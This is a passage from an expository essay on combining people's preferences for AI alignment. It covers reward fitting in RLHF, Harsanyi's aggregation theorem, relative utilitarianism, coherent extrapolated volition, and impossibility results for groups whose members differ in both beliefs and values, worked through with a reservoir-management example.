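Another remedy is to change how developers fit the reward. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) add a correction to the linear formula for each answer's reward. They look for rewards that respect unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as cycles allow, while keeping the corrections small. Answers that weren't in the data have no correction, so only the linear part can score them. For this reason, they also penalize the linear part for getting comparisons wrong.

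They tested the method on a dataset of 2,710 elections. In each election, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 elections.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear fit | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The new method was also about four times as fast. But these figures measure how well each method reproduced the rankings it learned from, and it might do worse on new answers.

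### Which combined reward is well defined?

Developers might be able to estimate each person's rewards and then combine them with an explicit formula. Shirali and colleagues asked which formulas would work. They considered formulas that take everyone's reward for an answer and return a single number. Different sets of individual rewards can fit the data equally well, and a formula should rank the answers the same way for all of these sets. Otherwise, the ranking would depend on an arbitrary choice among them.

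They proved that, under mild conditions, the formula must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the individual rewards plus a constant. This is because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to all of Ben's rewards doesn't change Ben's predicted choices, so it shouldn't change the group's ranking either.

| Answer | Ada's reward | Ben's reward | Lower of the two | Sum | Lower, after adding 10 to Ben's | Sum, after adding 10 to Ben's |
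|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

A rule that protects the worse-off person by scoring each answer by the lower of the two people's rewards picks Y before the change and X afterwards. The sum picks X both times. Multiplying people's rewards fails this test for the same reason as taking the lower one. The Borda count also passes the test without being affine, but it isn't a counterexample, because an answer's Borda score also depends on people's rewards for the other answers.

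The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues favour the average because, they argue, counting people unequally would need a strong justification. But the average relies on a common scale, which in the Bradley–Terry model comes from how consistently people choose. If Ada chooses X over Y 95% of the time and Ben chooses Y over X 73% of the time, their reward differences are about 3 and 1. The average therefore gives Ada about three times as much influence on this pair, even if Ben cares just as much but is less sure which answer is better.

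Developers also can't learn the average reward of each answer from anonymous comparisons, however many they collect. Suppose we make everyone's rewards a thousand times larger and add so many indifferent people that the original group is only a thousandth of the population. The average reward of every answer stays the same, but nearly all the choices are now coin flips. We could do the same to a population with the opposite average ranking, and its data would look almost identical.

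Shirali and colleagues show how to make DPO more accurate by using pairs of comparisons labeled by the same person. If developers can get every type of user to label every comparison, they can learn the policy that maximizes the average reward. But any version of DPO that is guaranteed to find this policy must discard the comparisons on which the types disagree. To use all the data, developers need a separate reward model for each type, which takes more computation to train and more storage.

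Another option is to stop giving each answer a single reward. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes drawing answers from a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities chosen so that an answer drawn from it is at least as likely to be preferred as one drawn any other way. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, it gets all the probability, so in our 60–40 example the system would always give answer A. In the cycle between Ada, Ben and Cleo, each option would have a one-third chance.

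There is a good argument for maximal lotteries when developers have only one anonymous comparison from each rater. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem about the worst case, measured by the highest possible average reward divided by the average reward the method achieves. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with reward differences multiplied by a number η. If η is large, this ratio can reach at least about η for the standard method but only about η/2 for maximal lotteries, and no other method can guarantee a lower ratio. Maximal lotteries still ignore how much people care, so the college chatbot would never mention the Pell Grant. They are also open to manipulation because they are efficient but aren't random dictatorships.

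### Is universal alignment impossible?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF, treating raters as the voters and the model's outputs as the options. He concluded that no voting rule can align a model with everyone while respecting democratic norms. He recommended that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for narrower groups of users.

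Mishra also used Sen's theorem to argue that RLHF can't respect the private preferences of more than one rater. In his example, two raters rank the statements that a political party is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. One ranks them complicated, fascist, not fascist. The other ranks them not fascist, complicated, fascist. This example doesn't produce the conflict, because Mishra lets the second rater decide both comparisons that involve "complicated". "Not fascist" therefore wins, and there is no statement that both raters prefer to it. In Sen's story of Prude and Lewd, each person decides one comparison, and a preference they share completes a cycle. The theorem holds, but it applies to a model only if several people have rights over its outputs and also care about what others see.

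The argument from Arrow proves less than Mishra claims. Standard RLHF doesn't have a dictator, because it gives up independence, as the effect of removing C showed. Developers could also compare how strong people's preferences are, which *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) presents as a way around the theorem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points to the large literature on weakening Arrow's conditions. In a discussion of Mishra, aashishreddy's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* quotes the economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit, who accept that the theorem is a constraint but don't think we have to abandon the goal of aligning AI with society as a whole.

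In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make a more recent argument that doesn't depend on Arrow's conditions. They suppose that each cultural group judges every action acceptable or unacceptable, and they call a model universally aligned if it only does things that all groups accept. They assume that each group's judgments are consistent, that at least two groups disagree about some action, and that the model can't avoid the problem by refusing to act. They conclude that no single model can be universally aligned.

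This conclusion doesn't follow from the stated assumptions. One group might accept jokes about religion and another might reject them, but both could accept an answer without a joke. The conclusion holds only if no useful action is acceptable to everyone, and then it is true almost by definition, because every group has a veto.

Habib and colleagues also argue that combining preferences can produce a model that fails every group. Suppose three groups have different favourite actions. Each scores its favourite 1 and everything else 0.2, and needs an average score of at least 0.6. A model that chooses among the three favourites with equal probability gives each group about 0.47. This is a real danger of mixing, but the example excludes any compromise that all three groups would score at 0.7. The model could also satisfy one group by always choosing its favourite, with the same total score,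 so the failure comes from treating the groups equally when they have almost nothing in common. Habib and colleagues recommend asking people which answers they find acceptable or would veto, as well as which of two they prefer. This would at least show developers whether a shared option exists.

### The beliefs behind a choice

All these methods start from the raters' choices, which may not mean what developers assume. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters often have no real preference between the answers, and that researchers should check for this before working on better ways to combine the data. If a pair of answers splits raters evenly, one comparison per rater can't show whether they are all indifferent or divided into two camps with strong opposing preferences.

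A rater's choice also mixes beliefs with values, as the owners' instructions did. Suppose Dana shares Ben's 20% forecast of a storm but has Ada's values. Ben and Dana both prefer an answer that recommends "hold" to one that recommends "release", so the reward model receives the same label from both. Then they both accept a better forecast that puts the chance of a storm at 40%. Ben still prefers to hold, by 80 to 40, but Dana switches to release, by 76 to 60. Their earlier labels don't contain the information needed to predict that only Dana would switch.

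A few researchers have started to study raters' beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) focuses on them and cites earlier work on separating goals from beliefs. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026) tries to recover hidden beliefs from raters' choices. Existing datasets, such as one in which people from different backgrounds rated the safety of chatbot conversations, don't record those beliefs, so the researchers created artificial data in which they knew each rater's belief. But a "belief" in that data is closer to a rule for choosing between options than to a probability for a state. Recovering such rules wouldn't show whether Ben holds the water because of the forecast or because of what a drought would do to the farm.

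Developers could ask raters for their forecasts separately. They could also state the probability of each outcome in the question, so that everyone who accepts those figures uses the same beliefs when choosing. The remaining disagreements would then be about values.

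## Adding up utilities when everyone shares the same beliefs

Suppose Ada and Ben both accept a forecast that puts the chance of a storm at 40%. They now disagree only about values, and the system can add up their utilities:

| | Harvest | Drought | Flood | Expected utility of release | Expected utility of hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100 | 60 | 0 | 76 | 60 |
| Ben | 100 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
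| Sum | 200 | 60 | 50 | 116 | 140 |

We can work out the last two figures in the bottom row by adding the owners' expected utilities for each act, or by adding their utilities for each outcome and then applying the forecast. Both methods give 116 and 140 because the owners use the same probabilities. The system therefore acts like one person with one belief and one utility function, it never goes against a preference the owners share, and both owners influence it. John Harsanyi proved that when people have the same beliefs, a rational group that respects their agreements has to add up their utilities in some way like this.

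### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, considered a group and its members who all rank the same lotteries. He made three assumptions:

- Every individual's ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so each individual maximizes expected utility.
- The group's ranking meets them too.
- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

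Whichever utility functions we use to represent these rankings, the group's utility for any outcome x is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

The constant b makes no difference to any choice. The weights a₁ to aₙ are the same for every outcome.

We can picture the proof on a map where Ada's expected utility increases to the east and Ben's to the north. Each lottery is a point on the map, and the group's utility for it is a height above that point. Two lotteries at the same point must have the same height, because the group must be indifferent between them when Ada and Ben both are. A 50–50 mixture of two lotteries lies halfway between their points, and its height is the average of theirs because the group maximizes expected utility. Other mixtures work the same way, with the position and height averaged according to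 the probabilities. The surface is therefore straight along every line across it, which makes it a plane. Its height is a constant plus a fixed amount for each unit of Ada's utility and a fixed amount for each unit of Ben's, and those two amounts are the weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that relies on coin flips. Suppose Ada and Ben could each get a new pump. With one coin, both get a pump on heads and neither does on tails. With another, only Ada gets one on heads and only Ben does on tails. Each owner has a 50% chance of a pump either way, so if each cares only about their own pump, the group must be indifferent between the coins. It follows that the group's utility for "both" plus its utility for "neither" equals its utility for "only Ada" plus its utility for "only Ben". If we set "neither" at zero, the value of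 two pumps is the sum of their separate values. The group therefore can't prefer the first coin because it always leaves the owners equal.

### A rule that breaks a shared preference

Suppose a designer wants to protect whichever owner does worse. The system gives each outcome the lower of the owners' two utilities, and then maximizes the expected value of that number. For this example, we can treat the results of release, half and hold as certain:

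| Option | Ada | Ben | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Hold | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Coin flip between release and hold | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Both owners prefer the coin flip to half, because the flip gives each of them an expected utility of 50 and half gives each of them 40. The system prefers half, because either result of the flip leaves one owner with nothing. On the map, half lies southwest of the coin flip, and the surface isn't flat.

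Maximizing a weighted sum always avoids this mistake. However we split a total weight of 1 between Ada and Ben, half scores 40, while the better of release and hold scores at least 50. The online essay *Complete Class* makes the converse point. If lotteries are available and no option is better for everyone than the group's choice, we can draw a straight line between that choice and all the points that are better for everyone. The slope of that line gives weights under which the group's choice scores best.

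Real systems will meet Harsanyi's conditions only roughly. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that small violations change the result only slightly. Suppose the group maximizes expected utility on a scale from 0 to 100, and whenever everyone likes x at least as much as y, the group scores x no more than 4 points below y. Then the group's utility function is within 2 points of some weighted sum of the members' utilities at every option.

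### What unanimity does to the weights

Indifference alone is a weak demand. It allows a negative weight, so a controller that always tried to make Ben worse off would satisfy Harsanyi's original assumptions. Stronger forms of the Pareto condition rule this out:

| Pareto condition | What the weights can be | What the condition still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Positive, zero or negative | Ignoring people or working against them |
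| Weak | None negative, at least one positive | Ignoring everyone but one person |
| Strong, together with indifference | All positive | Very unequal weights |

The result in the middle row requires at least one pair of options on which everyone has the same strict preference, because otherwise the weak condition never applies.

A weight of 1 for Ada and 0 for Ben meets the weak condition, since the system prefers whatever both owners prefer. Dictatorship is still possible, but it is now only one of many options. The strong condition rules out dictatorship whenever Ben cares about something Ada is indifferent to, such as the color of a warning light, though a weight of one millionth for Ben would meet the condition.

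The weights aren't always unique. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, show that they are unique if nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Suppose Cleo's utility is always exactly Ada's plus Ben's. Giving all three a weight of 1 produces the same group utility as giving Ada and Ben weights of 3 and Cleo a weight of −1. The system behaves identically under both sets of weights, even though the second seems to count Cleo's utility against her.

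A related problem arises when people care about each other. If Ben cares only about his own happiness, and Ada cares equally about hers and his, adding their utilities gives Ben's happiness three times the weight of Ada's. A designer might want to correct for this, but the theorem doesn't require it.

### How this avoids Arrow's result

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single profile, so it doesn't use Arrow's independence condition. Preferences over lotteries also contain information that simple rankings lack, such as how bad a flood is for Ada compared with a drought.

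This information isn't enough for a rule that works for every profile. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show that even when the individuals and the group all maximize expected utility, no rule can simultaneously meet the strong Pareto condition, treat everyone alike, ignore people's preferences about unavailable options, and keep its ranking of the remaining options when one becomes unavailable. Arrow assumed the last condition without listing it.

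When only two options are available, a person's preferences over lotteries between them show which one they prefer, but not by how much, since there is nothing to compare the difference with. Peitler and Schlag use an example from the economist David Pearce about five children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. The four prefer x and the fifth prefers y. The four children's preferences about their own deaths show how little one more toy matters to them, but a rule that meets Arrow's independence condition has to ignore those preferences when ranking x and y.

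A weighted sum can use this information because it gives up independence, and so it avoids a dictator. But someone has to decide which comparisons set the scale.

### Do these utilities measure anyone's welfare?

Harsanyi thought he had found a new argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Amartya Sen replied that the theorem yields "only linearity". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities represent choices between lotteries, and there may be no reason to think they also measure how well someone's life goes.

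In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare, so people are averse to risking it. One outcome gives Ada and Ben 5 units of welfare each, and another gives Ada 10 and Ben none. Total welfare is 10 in both, but the sum of utilities is about 4.5 for the equal outcome and 3.2 for the unequal one. Although the group still adds up utilities, it gives priority to people who are worse off, which utilitarians reject. Harsanyi's theorem therefore makes the group's attitude to inequality depend on people's attitudes to risk, and reaching utilitarianism takes a separate argument that people should be neutral about gambles with their own welfare. That claim is hard to believe if it means that a coin flip between doubling your welfare and losing all of it is as good as keeping what you have.

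John Weymark added that the choice of scale is a convention. We could represent Ada's preferences by the squares of her utilities if we also changed how we calculate expectations. The group's utility would then no longer be a sum of the individuals' numbers, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer by starting with a traditional utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare. They assume that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to lotteries while maximizing expected utility and respecting unanimous indifference. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the ranking also follows a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. If one unit of welfare moves from Ben to Ada, total welfare stays the same, so Ada's weighted gain in utility must equal Ben's weighted loss. If this holds at every level of welfare, each person's utility must rise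 in a straight line with their welfare, and the two measures agree.

The argument depends on the assumption that the ranking can be extended. This assumption fails in the square-root case, because no ranking by total welfare is also a ranking by weighted sums of square roots. The argument therefore gives only utilitarians who accept Harsanyi's conditions a reason to think that people are neutral about risks to their welfare.

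Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, instead questions whether there was ever an exact quantity of welfare for Harsanyi to get wrong. If someone says one box is twice the size of another, they might mean its height or its volume. Early utilitarians' talk of twice as much happiness may have been just as ambiguous, in which case Harsanyi was free to make it precise using choices between lotteries. But there are rival methods, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention asking how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in another. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that he and Sen had overlooked a relevant feature of expected utility theory, but he still didn't accept the defence of Harsanyi that rested on it.

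This dispute matters less for the gate controller than for moral philosophy. If Ada and Ben only want a system that acts consistently and never goes against a preference they share, they need a weighted sum of their utilities, whatever the utilities measure. The dispute matters more if a designer defends particular weights by claiming that they produce the most welfare.

### The value of a fair chance

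In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's assumption that the group maximizes expected utility. Suppose there is only one pump, and Ada and Ben each value getting it at 1 and not getting it at 0. With equal weights, giving it to Ada, giving it to Ben and flipping a coin for it all score 1. Many people think the coin flip is better, because it gives both owners a chance. But a group that maximizes expected utility can never prefer a lottery to every one of its possible results. And if Ada values the pump at 1.01, the system must give it to her without a flip. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, think the common judgment in favour of such lotteries undermines Harsanyi's argument.

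One reply is that "Ben loses a fair coin flip" and "the system passes Ben over" are different outcomes. If losing a fair flip is worth 0.2 to the loser, flipping scores 1.2 and the system will flip the coin. This reply works if the owners themselves care about fairness. If neither does, a designer who adds a fairness term to the group's utility may create a system that rejects something they both want.

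Valuing the flip for its own sake also creates a practical problem. If the coin lands in Ada's favour, the system can give her the pump or flip again, and if it always prefers to flip, it will never hand over the pump. To stop, it has to take into account that Ben has already had a chance, which means treating the history as part of the outcome. Diamond's objection is therefore a good reason to describe outcomes carefully, but it defeats the theorem only if fairness matters in a way that no individual's preferences reflect.

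### Finding a common scale

Someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's assumptions still has to choose the weights. In the table at the start of this section, equal weights favour hold by 140 to 116. If we write Ada's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1,000, they represent the same preferences, but equal weights now favour release by 800 to 680. Cutting Ada's weight to a tenth would restore the original decision. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until we say how one unit of Ada's utility compares with one of Ben's.

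Harsanyi thought that people make such comparisons all the time, and that a rational group has to act as if it made them. He also suggested imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone, with that person's tastes and circumstances. Mongin (2001), *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics*, argues that this thought experiment doesn't settle the weights. Two observers might disagree about whether it is worse to be Ada in a flood or Ben in a drought, and they would then get different sums.

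In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends a psychological unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. This makes the scale partly a factual matter. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, with this unit, the same rise in income counts as a bigger gain for someone who notices finer differences. We would need some reason to think that this person really benefits more.

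Relative utilitarianism avoids these questions by setting each person's utility at 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best, then adding up the utilities. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) describes how Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived this rule in 1999 from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. In place of independence, they required only that the ranking not depend on people's preferences about redundant options, which are options that everyone finds exactly as good as one already being considered. The rule is simple, treats everyone alike, and limits how much anyone can gain by having extreme preferences.

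Its results depend on which options we use to set the scale. Peitler and Schlag show that we can use either the options now available or every option that could arise. In the example of the five children, scaling over the two available options gives each of the four children 1 for x and 0 for y, and the fifth child the reverse. Option x wins by 4 to 1, so a child dies to give four others one more toy each. If the scale also includes each child's own death, the difference between 1,000 and 1,001 toys shrinks to almost nothing. If 1,000 toys scores 0.999, for example, y wins by about 5 to 4.

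The wider scale can also seem unfair. Suppose the dam could collapse, though neither release nor hold would cause it. Ada thinks a collapse would be as bad as a flood. Ben rates it at −900 on his original scale, far below anything else. On the new scale, drought is worth 0.9 to Ben and flood 0.95.

| Outcomes that set the scale | Sum for release | Sum for hold |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest, drought, flood | 1.16 | 1.40 |
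| Harvest, drought, flood, collapse | 1.70 | 1.58 |

Ben's dread of something that isn't going to happen changes the decision from hold to release and cuts his influence over the ordinary running of the reservoir to a tenth of what it was. A fixed list of outcomes at least keeps the scale from changing with each decision, but whoever writes the list has a good deal of power over the results.

### An AI that follows humanity's extrapolated wishes

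In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. This raises the problem of how to combine those wishes. In the forum thread *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), the commenter Qiaochu_Yuan replied to worries about Arrow-style theorems by suggesting that Harsanyi's theorem was more relevant.

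The forum writer AlexMennen made the full argument in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. AlexMennen assumed that every person and the AI maximize expected utility, that the AI prefers option A to option B whenever everyone does, and that at least one such pair of options exists. AlexMennen concluded that the AI must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities, and that people who dislike this should learn to like it.

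These assumptions cover only strict preferences, so we still have to show that the AI must be indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and everyone prefers C to D. Mix a small chance of C into A, and the same chance of D into B. Everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI must too, however small the chance is. But if the AI strictly preferred B to A, it would prefer the second mixture when the chance was small enough, so it can't strictly prefer B. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that it can't strictly prefer A either.

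AlexMennen used the result to argue against adding a separate term for equality, since an AI with that term might choose something that everyone thinks is worse. AlexMennen also argued that people's aversion to risk already gives equality the importance it deserves. One commenter objected that nobody has to accept a theorem's conclusion, because they can always reject a premise.

Several replies did so. One was that people don't maximize expected utility. Supporters hoped that extrapolation would make people's preferences consistent, but this is a hope about the procedure and not part of the theorem. Another commenter rejected the requirement that the AI maximize expected utility, because a fair AI would roll a die to decide which of six people gets the last slice of pie. AlexMennen answered with an example about policies:

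| Option | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 |

Suppose the AI will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between B and C, with equal probability. If it protects the worse-off person, it will pick B in either case, and each person's expected utility is 1. If it maximizes the sum, it will pick A in the first case and C in the second, and each person's expected utility is 2. Both people would therefore choose the second policy in advance. This argument for maximizing the sum is strong when gains and losses will even out over many decisions, but weaker when the same person keeps losing.

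Bargaining raises a harder problem. Suppose one party wants to turn at least 90% of the universe into paperclips, another wants to do the same with staples, and neither places any value on a smaller share. Without the AI they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. If the AI picks a winner, the other party's chance falls from 30% to zero, so that party would rather have no AI. A 50–50 lottery is better for both than fighting, but an AI that maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers the lottery to both of its outcomes. The parties could flip a coin first and then build an AI that serves the winner. One participant objected that the parties would then have to work out the whole compromise themselves, and the AI wouldn't embody what they jointly want.

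Others pointed out that the theorem allows an AI to serve one person and ignore everyone else, since that AI also maximizes a weighted sum, with all the other weights at zero. AlexMennen agreed that the condition doesn't exclude every bad way of combining preferences. Being free to choose the weights also helps with "utility monsters", who get so much more utility from resources than anyone else that maximizing a simple sum would give them everything. The designer can reduce their weight, but people who disagree about fairness will then disagree about the weights. *Complete Class* accepts this and treats the case for equal weights as a separate question that the theorem doesn't settle.

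In the last exchange, one commenter mentioned the mostly negative results about combining the preferences of people with different beliefs. AlexMennen replied that the AI could make better forecasts than anyone else, and could estimate what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as it did. This restores Harsanyi's assumption of shared beliefs if people would accept the AI's forecast as their own. If Ben still thinks the chance of a storm is 20%, the system may override a preference that he and Ada share.

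## Why different beliefs and different values leave only a dictator

Ada and Ben now go back to their own forecasts. Ada puts the chance of a storm at 40%, and Ben puts it at 20%. They still want a system that acts on one belief and one utility function, never goes against a preference they share, and gives each of them some influence. Between 1979 and 1995, researchers proved on weaker and weaker assumptions that no system can meet all three conditions when two people differ in both beliefs and values. If it acts on one belief and one utility function, it can respect the preferences they share only by copying one person's preferences and ignoring the other's.

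### Combining forecasts and values separately

A designer might build the system in two parts, one to combine the owners' forecasts and one to combine their values. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied rules of this kind. They made three assumptions:

- The group's belief depends only on the members' beliefs, and its values depend only on the members' values.
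- If all the members have the same belief, the group has it too.
- The group never chooses an act if everyone prefers some other available act.

They proved that the rule for beliefs must then be dictatorial.

We can see the difficulty if the system averages the two forecasts to get 30%. Suppose the owners are considering a contract that gives Ada some of Ben's grazing land if there is a storm, and Ben some of Ada's if there isn't. The table shows how the contract would change each owner's utility.

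| Owner | Storm | No storm | Expected change, own forecast | Expected change, 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (40%) | +2 | −1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Ben (20%) | −3 | +1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Both owners want the contract. Ada gains if the chance of a storm is above a third, and Ben gains if it is below a quarter. The system's forecast of 30% falls between the two, so it expects both owners to lose and will reject the contract however it weights their utilities. Any compromise forecast between 20% and 40% leads to the same problem for some choice of stakes. The system can't avoid this by adjusting its forecast, because the forecast isn't allowed to depend on what the owners value.

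Adopting Ada's forecast doesn't solve the problem by itself. At her 40%, Ben's expected change is 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 1 = −0.6, so with equal weights the contract scores 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The system will accept it only if Ben's weight is at most a third of Ada's. If a second contract has a tenth of the stakes for Ada and the same stakes for Ben, the limit falls to a thirtieth. The limit approaches zero as Ada's stakes shrink further, so a system that uses her forecast has to use her values too.

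Mongin and Pivato point out that Hylland and Zeckhauser also relied on a version of Arrow's independence condition. A critic could therefore blame the dictatorship result on that condition or on the decision to aggregate beliefs and values separately.

### Dick and Jane

Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish needed neither assumption in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989). They asked which combinations of a belief and a utility function would respect every preference shared by two people whose preferences are fixed. The group could form its belief in any way, even one that depended on the members' values.

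In their example, Dick and Jane disagree about the probability of an event E and about the value of one reward. They agree that this reward is better than the worst one available and worse than the best. We can set the value of the worst at 0 and the best at 1.

| Person | Probability of E (P) | Utility of the middle reward (U) |
|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average of the two | 0.2 | 0.25 |

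An act can give a lottery in each state, and Dick and Jane accept the probabilities in these lotteries. A bet that pays the best reward if E happens and the worst if it doesn't has an expected utility equal to the probability of E. Dick and Jane both prefer any chance of the best reward above 30% to this bet, and both prefer the bet to any chance below 10%, so a compromise must have a P between 0.1 and 0.3. Comparing the middle reward with chances of the best one in the same way puts U between 0.1 and 0.4.

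On a graph of P against U, the possible compromises now fill a box with Dick at one corner and Jane at the opposite one. We can use two acts to rule out the average, in the middle of the box, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. Each act gives either the reward listed or the worst reward.

| Act | If E happens | If E doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | 80% chance of the middle reward | 3.5% chance of the best reward |
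| g | 21.5% chance of the best reward | 20% chance of the middle reward |

Dick's expected utility is 0.0395 for both acts, and Jane's is 0.1205 for both. The average agent gets 0.068 from f and 0.083 from g. For any P and U, the difference is:

EU(f) − EU(g) = (P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) − 0.015

We can improve f slightly by replacing a 1% chance of the worst reward with a 1% chance of the best in both states. Dick and Jane both strictly prefer the improved f to g, but the average agent still prefers g, by 0.083 to 0.078, against their unanimous preference.

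Dick and Jane both prefer f however small we make the improvement, so a compromise must make (P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) greater than 0.015 minus any positive amount, which means at least 0.015. The average agent scores 0. Dick scores (−0.1) × (−0.15) = 0.015, and Jane scores 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. Nothing else in the box scores that much, because P is never more than 0.1 from 0.2, U is never more than 0.15 from 0.25, and combining one person's belief with the other's values gives −0.015. The compromise must therefore adopt both Dick's belief and his values, or both Jane's belief and hers.

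So far we have used only the weak Pareto condition. The strong condition also excludes the two corners, which leaves no possible combination of belief and utility function for the group. Dick is indifferent between the bet on E and a 10% chance of the best reward, while Jane prefers the bet. The group must therefore prefer the bet, but with Dick's belief it would be indifferent. Similarly, Jane is indifferent between the bet and a 30% chance, while Dick prefers the 30% chance, so the group can't have Jane's belief either.

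The result holds even when Dick and Jane differ only slightly. Suppose their probabilities differ by only 0.01, and so do their utilities for the middle reward. We can build a similar pair of acts for which the number to reach is 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, and again only Dick and Jane reach it. Disagreeing about the probability of one event and the utility of one reward is enough to exclude every compromise, even if they agree about everything else.

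But compromising does less harm when people disagree less. Suppose the average agent goes against a shared preference between two acts that involve only E and these three rewards. A little algebra shows that Dick's and Jane's losses average at most twice that number, or 0.00005 on a scale where the best reward is worth 1. People who nearly agree might reasonably accept a loss this small.

Dick and Jane also like f for different reasons. Jane expects to gain from it if E happens, and Dick expects to gain if it doesn't. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that a group need not respect agreements of this kind.

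### Mongin's theorem

In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin proved a similar result in Savage's framework, where acts have no agreed probabilities. He assumed that the individuals and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, that the group meets a Pareto condition, and, for some versions, that everyone ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way. Welfare economists had reached similar conclusions earlier, but Mongin and Pivato explain that those earlier results relied on strong assumptions about how utility depends on the goods people consume.

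The first step is to show, much as Harsanyi's theorem does, that the group's expected utility for an act must be a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities for it, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. Harsanyi's proof used lotteries to mix options, while Mongin's used Savage's assumption that we can divide events into smaller and smaller ones.

The second step asks whether such a sum can come from one belief and one utility function. We can test this with Ada's and Ben's original numbers. Give them equal weights, multiply each owner's utility for an outcome by that owner's probability for the state, and add the results:

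| State | Harvest | Drought | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 60 | 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 24 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| No storm | 0.6 × 100 + 0.8 × 100 = 140 | 0.6 × 60 + 0.8 × 0 = 36 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 50 = 40 |

Savage's framework includes acts that produce any outcome in any state, such as a flood on a dry day because the gates have jammed open. The group prefers a drought to a flood by 24 to 10 in a storm, but prefers a flood by 40 to 36 when there is no storm. A single utility function can't represent both preferences, because it ranks drought and flood the same way in both states.

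Perhaps other weights would work. Let Ada's weight be a and Ben's be b. With one utility function, the loss from a drought instead of a harvest must be the same fraction of the loss from a flood in both states. Here are the losses:

| State | Loss from a drought | Loss from a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 16a + 20b | 40a + 10b |
| No storm | 24a + 80b | 60a + 40b |

The two fractions are equal only if multiplying diagonally across the table gives the same result both ways. The two products differ by:

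a × b × (0.4 − 0.2) × (100 × 100 − 40 × 50) = 1,600ab

The difference is zero only if one of the four factors is zero. The third factor is the gap between the owners' beliefs, and the fourth measures how far their values differ. Ada and Ben disagree about both, so a or b must be zero, and the system has to ignore one of the two owners.

Comparing utilities between people doesn't help here, although it provided a way around Arrow's theorem. The owners could use such comparisons to choose fair values of a and b, but the proof holds for every a and b.

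What is left depends on the Pareto condition. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin gives the results for two people whose beliefs differ and whose values are neither the same nor exactly opposed:

| Pareto condition | What the group can be |
|---|---|
| Indifference | A copy of one person, or a copy with that person's values reversed |
| Weak | A copy of one person |
| Strong | Nothing, because no group preference meets the condition |

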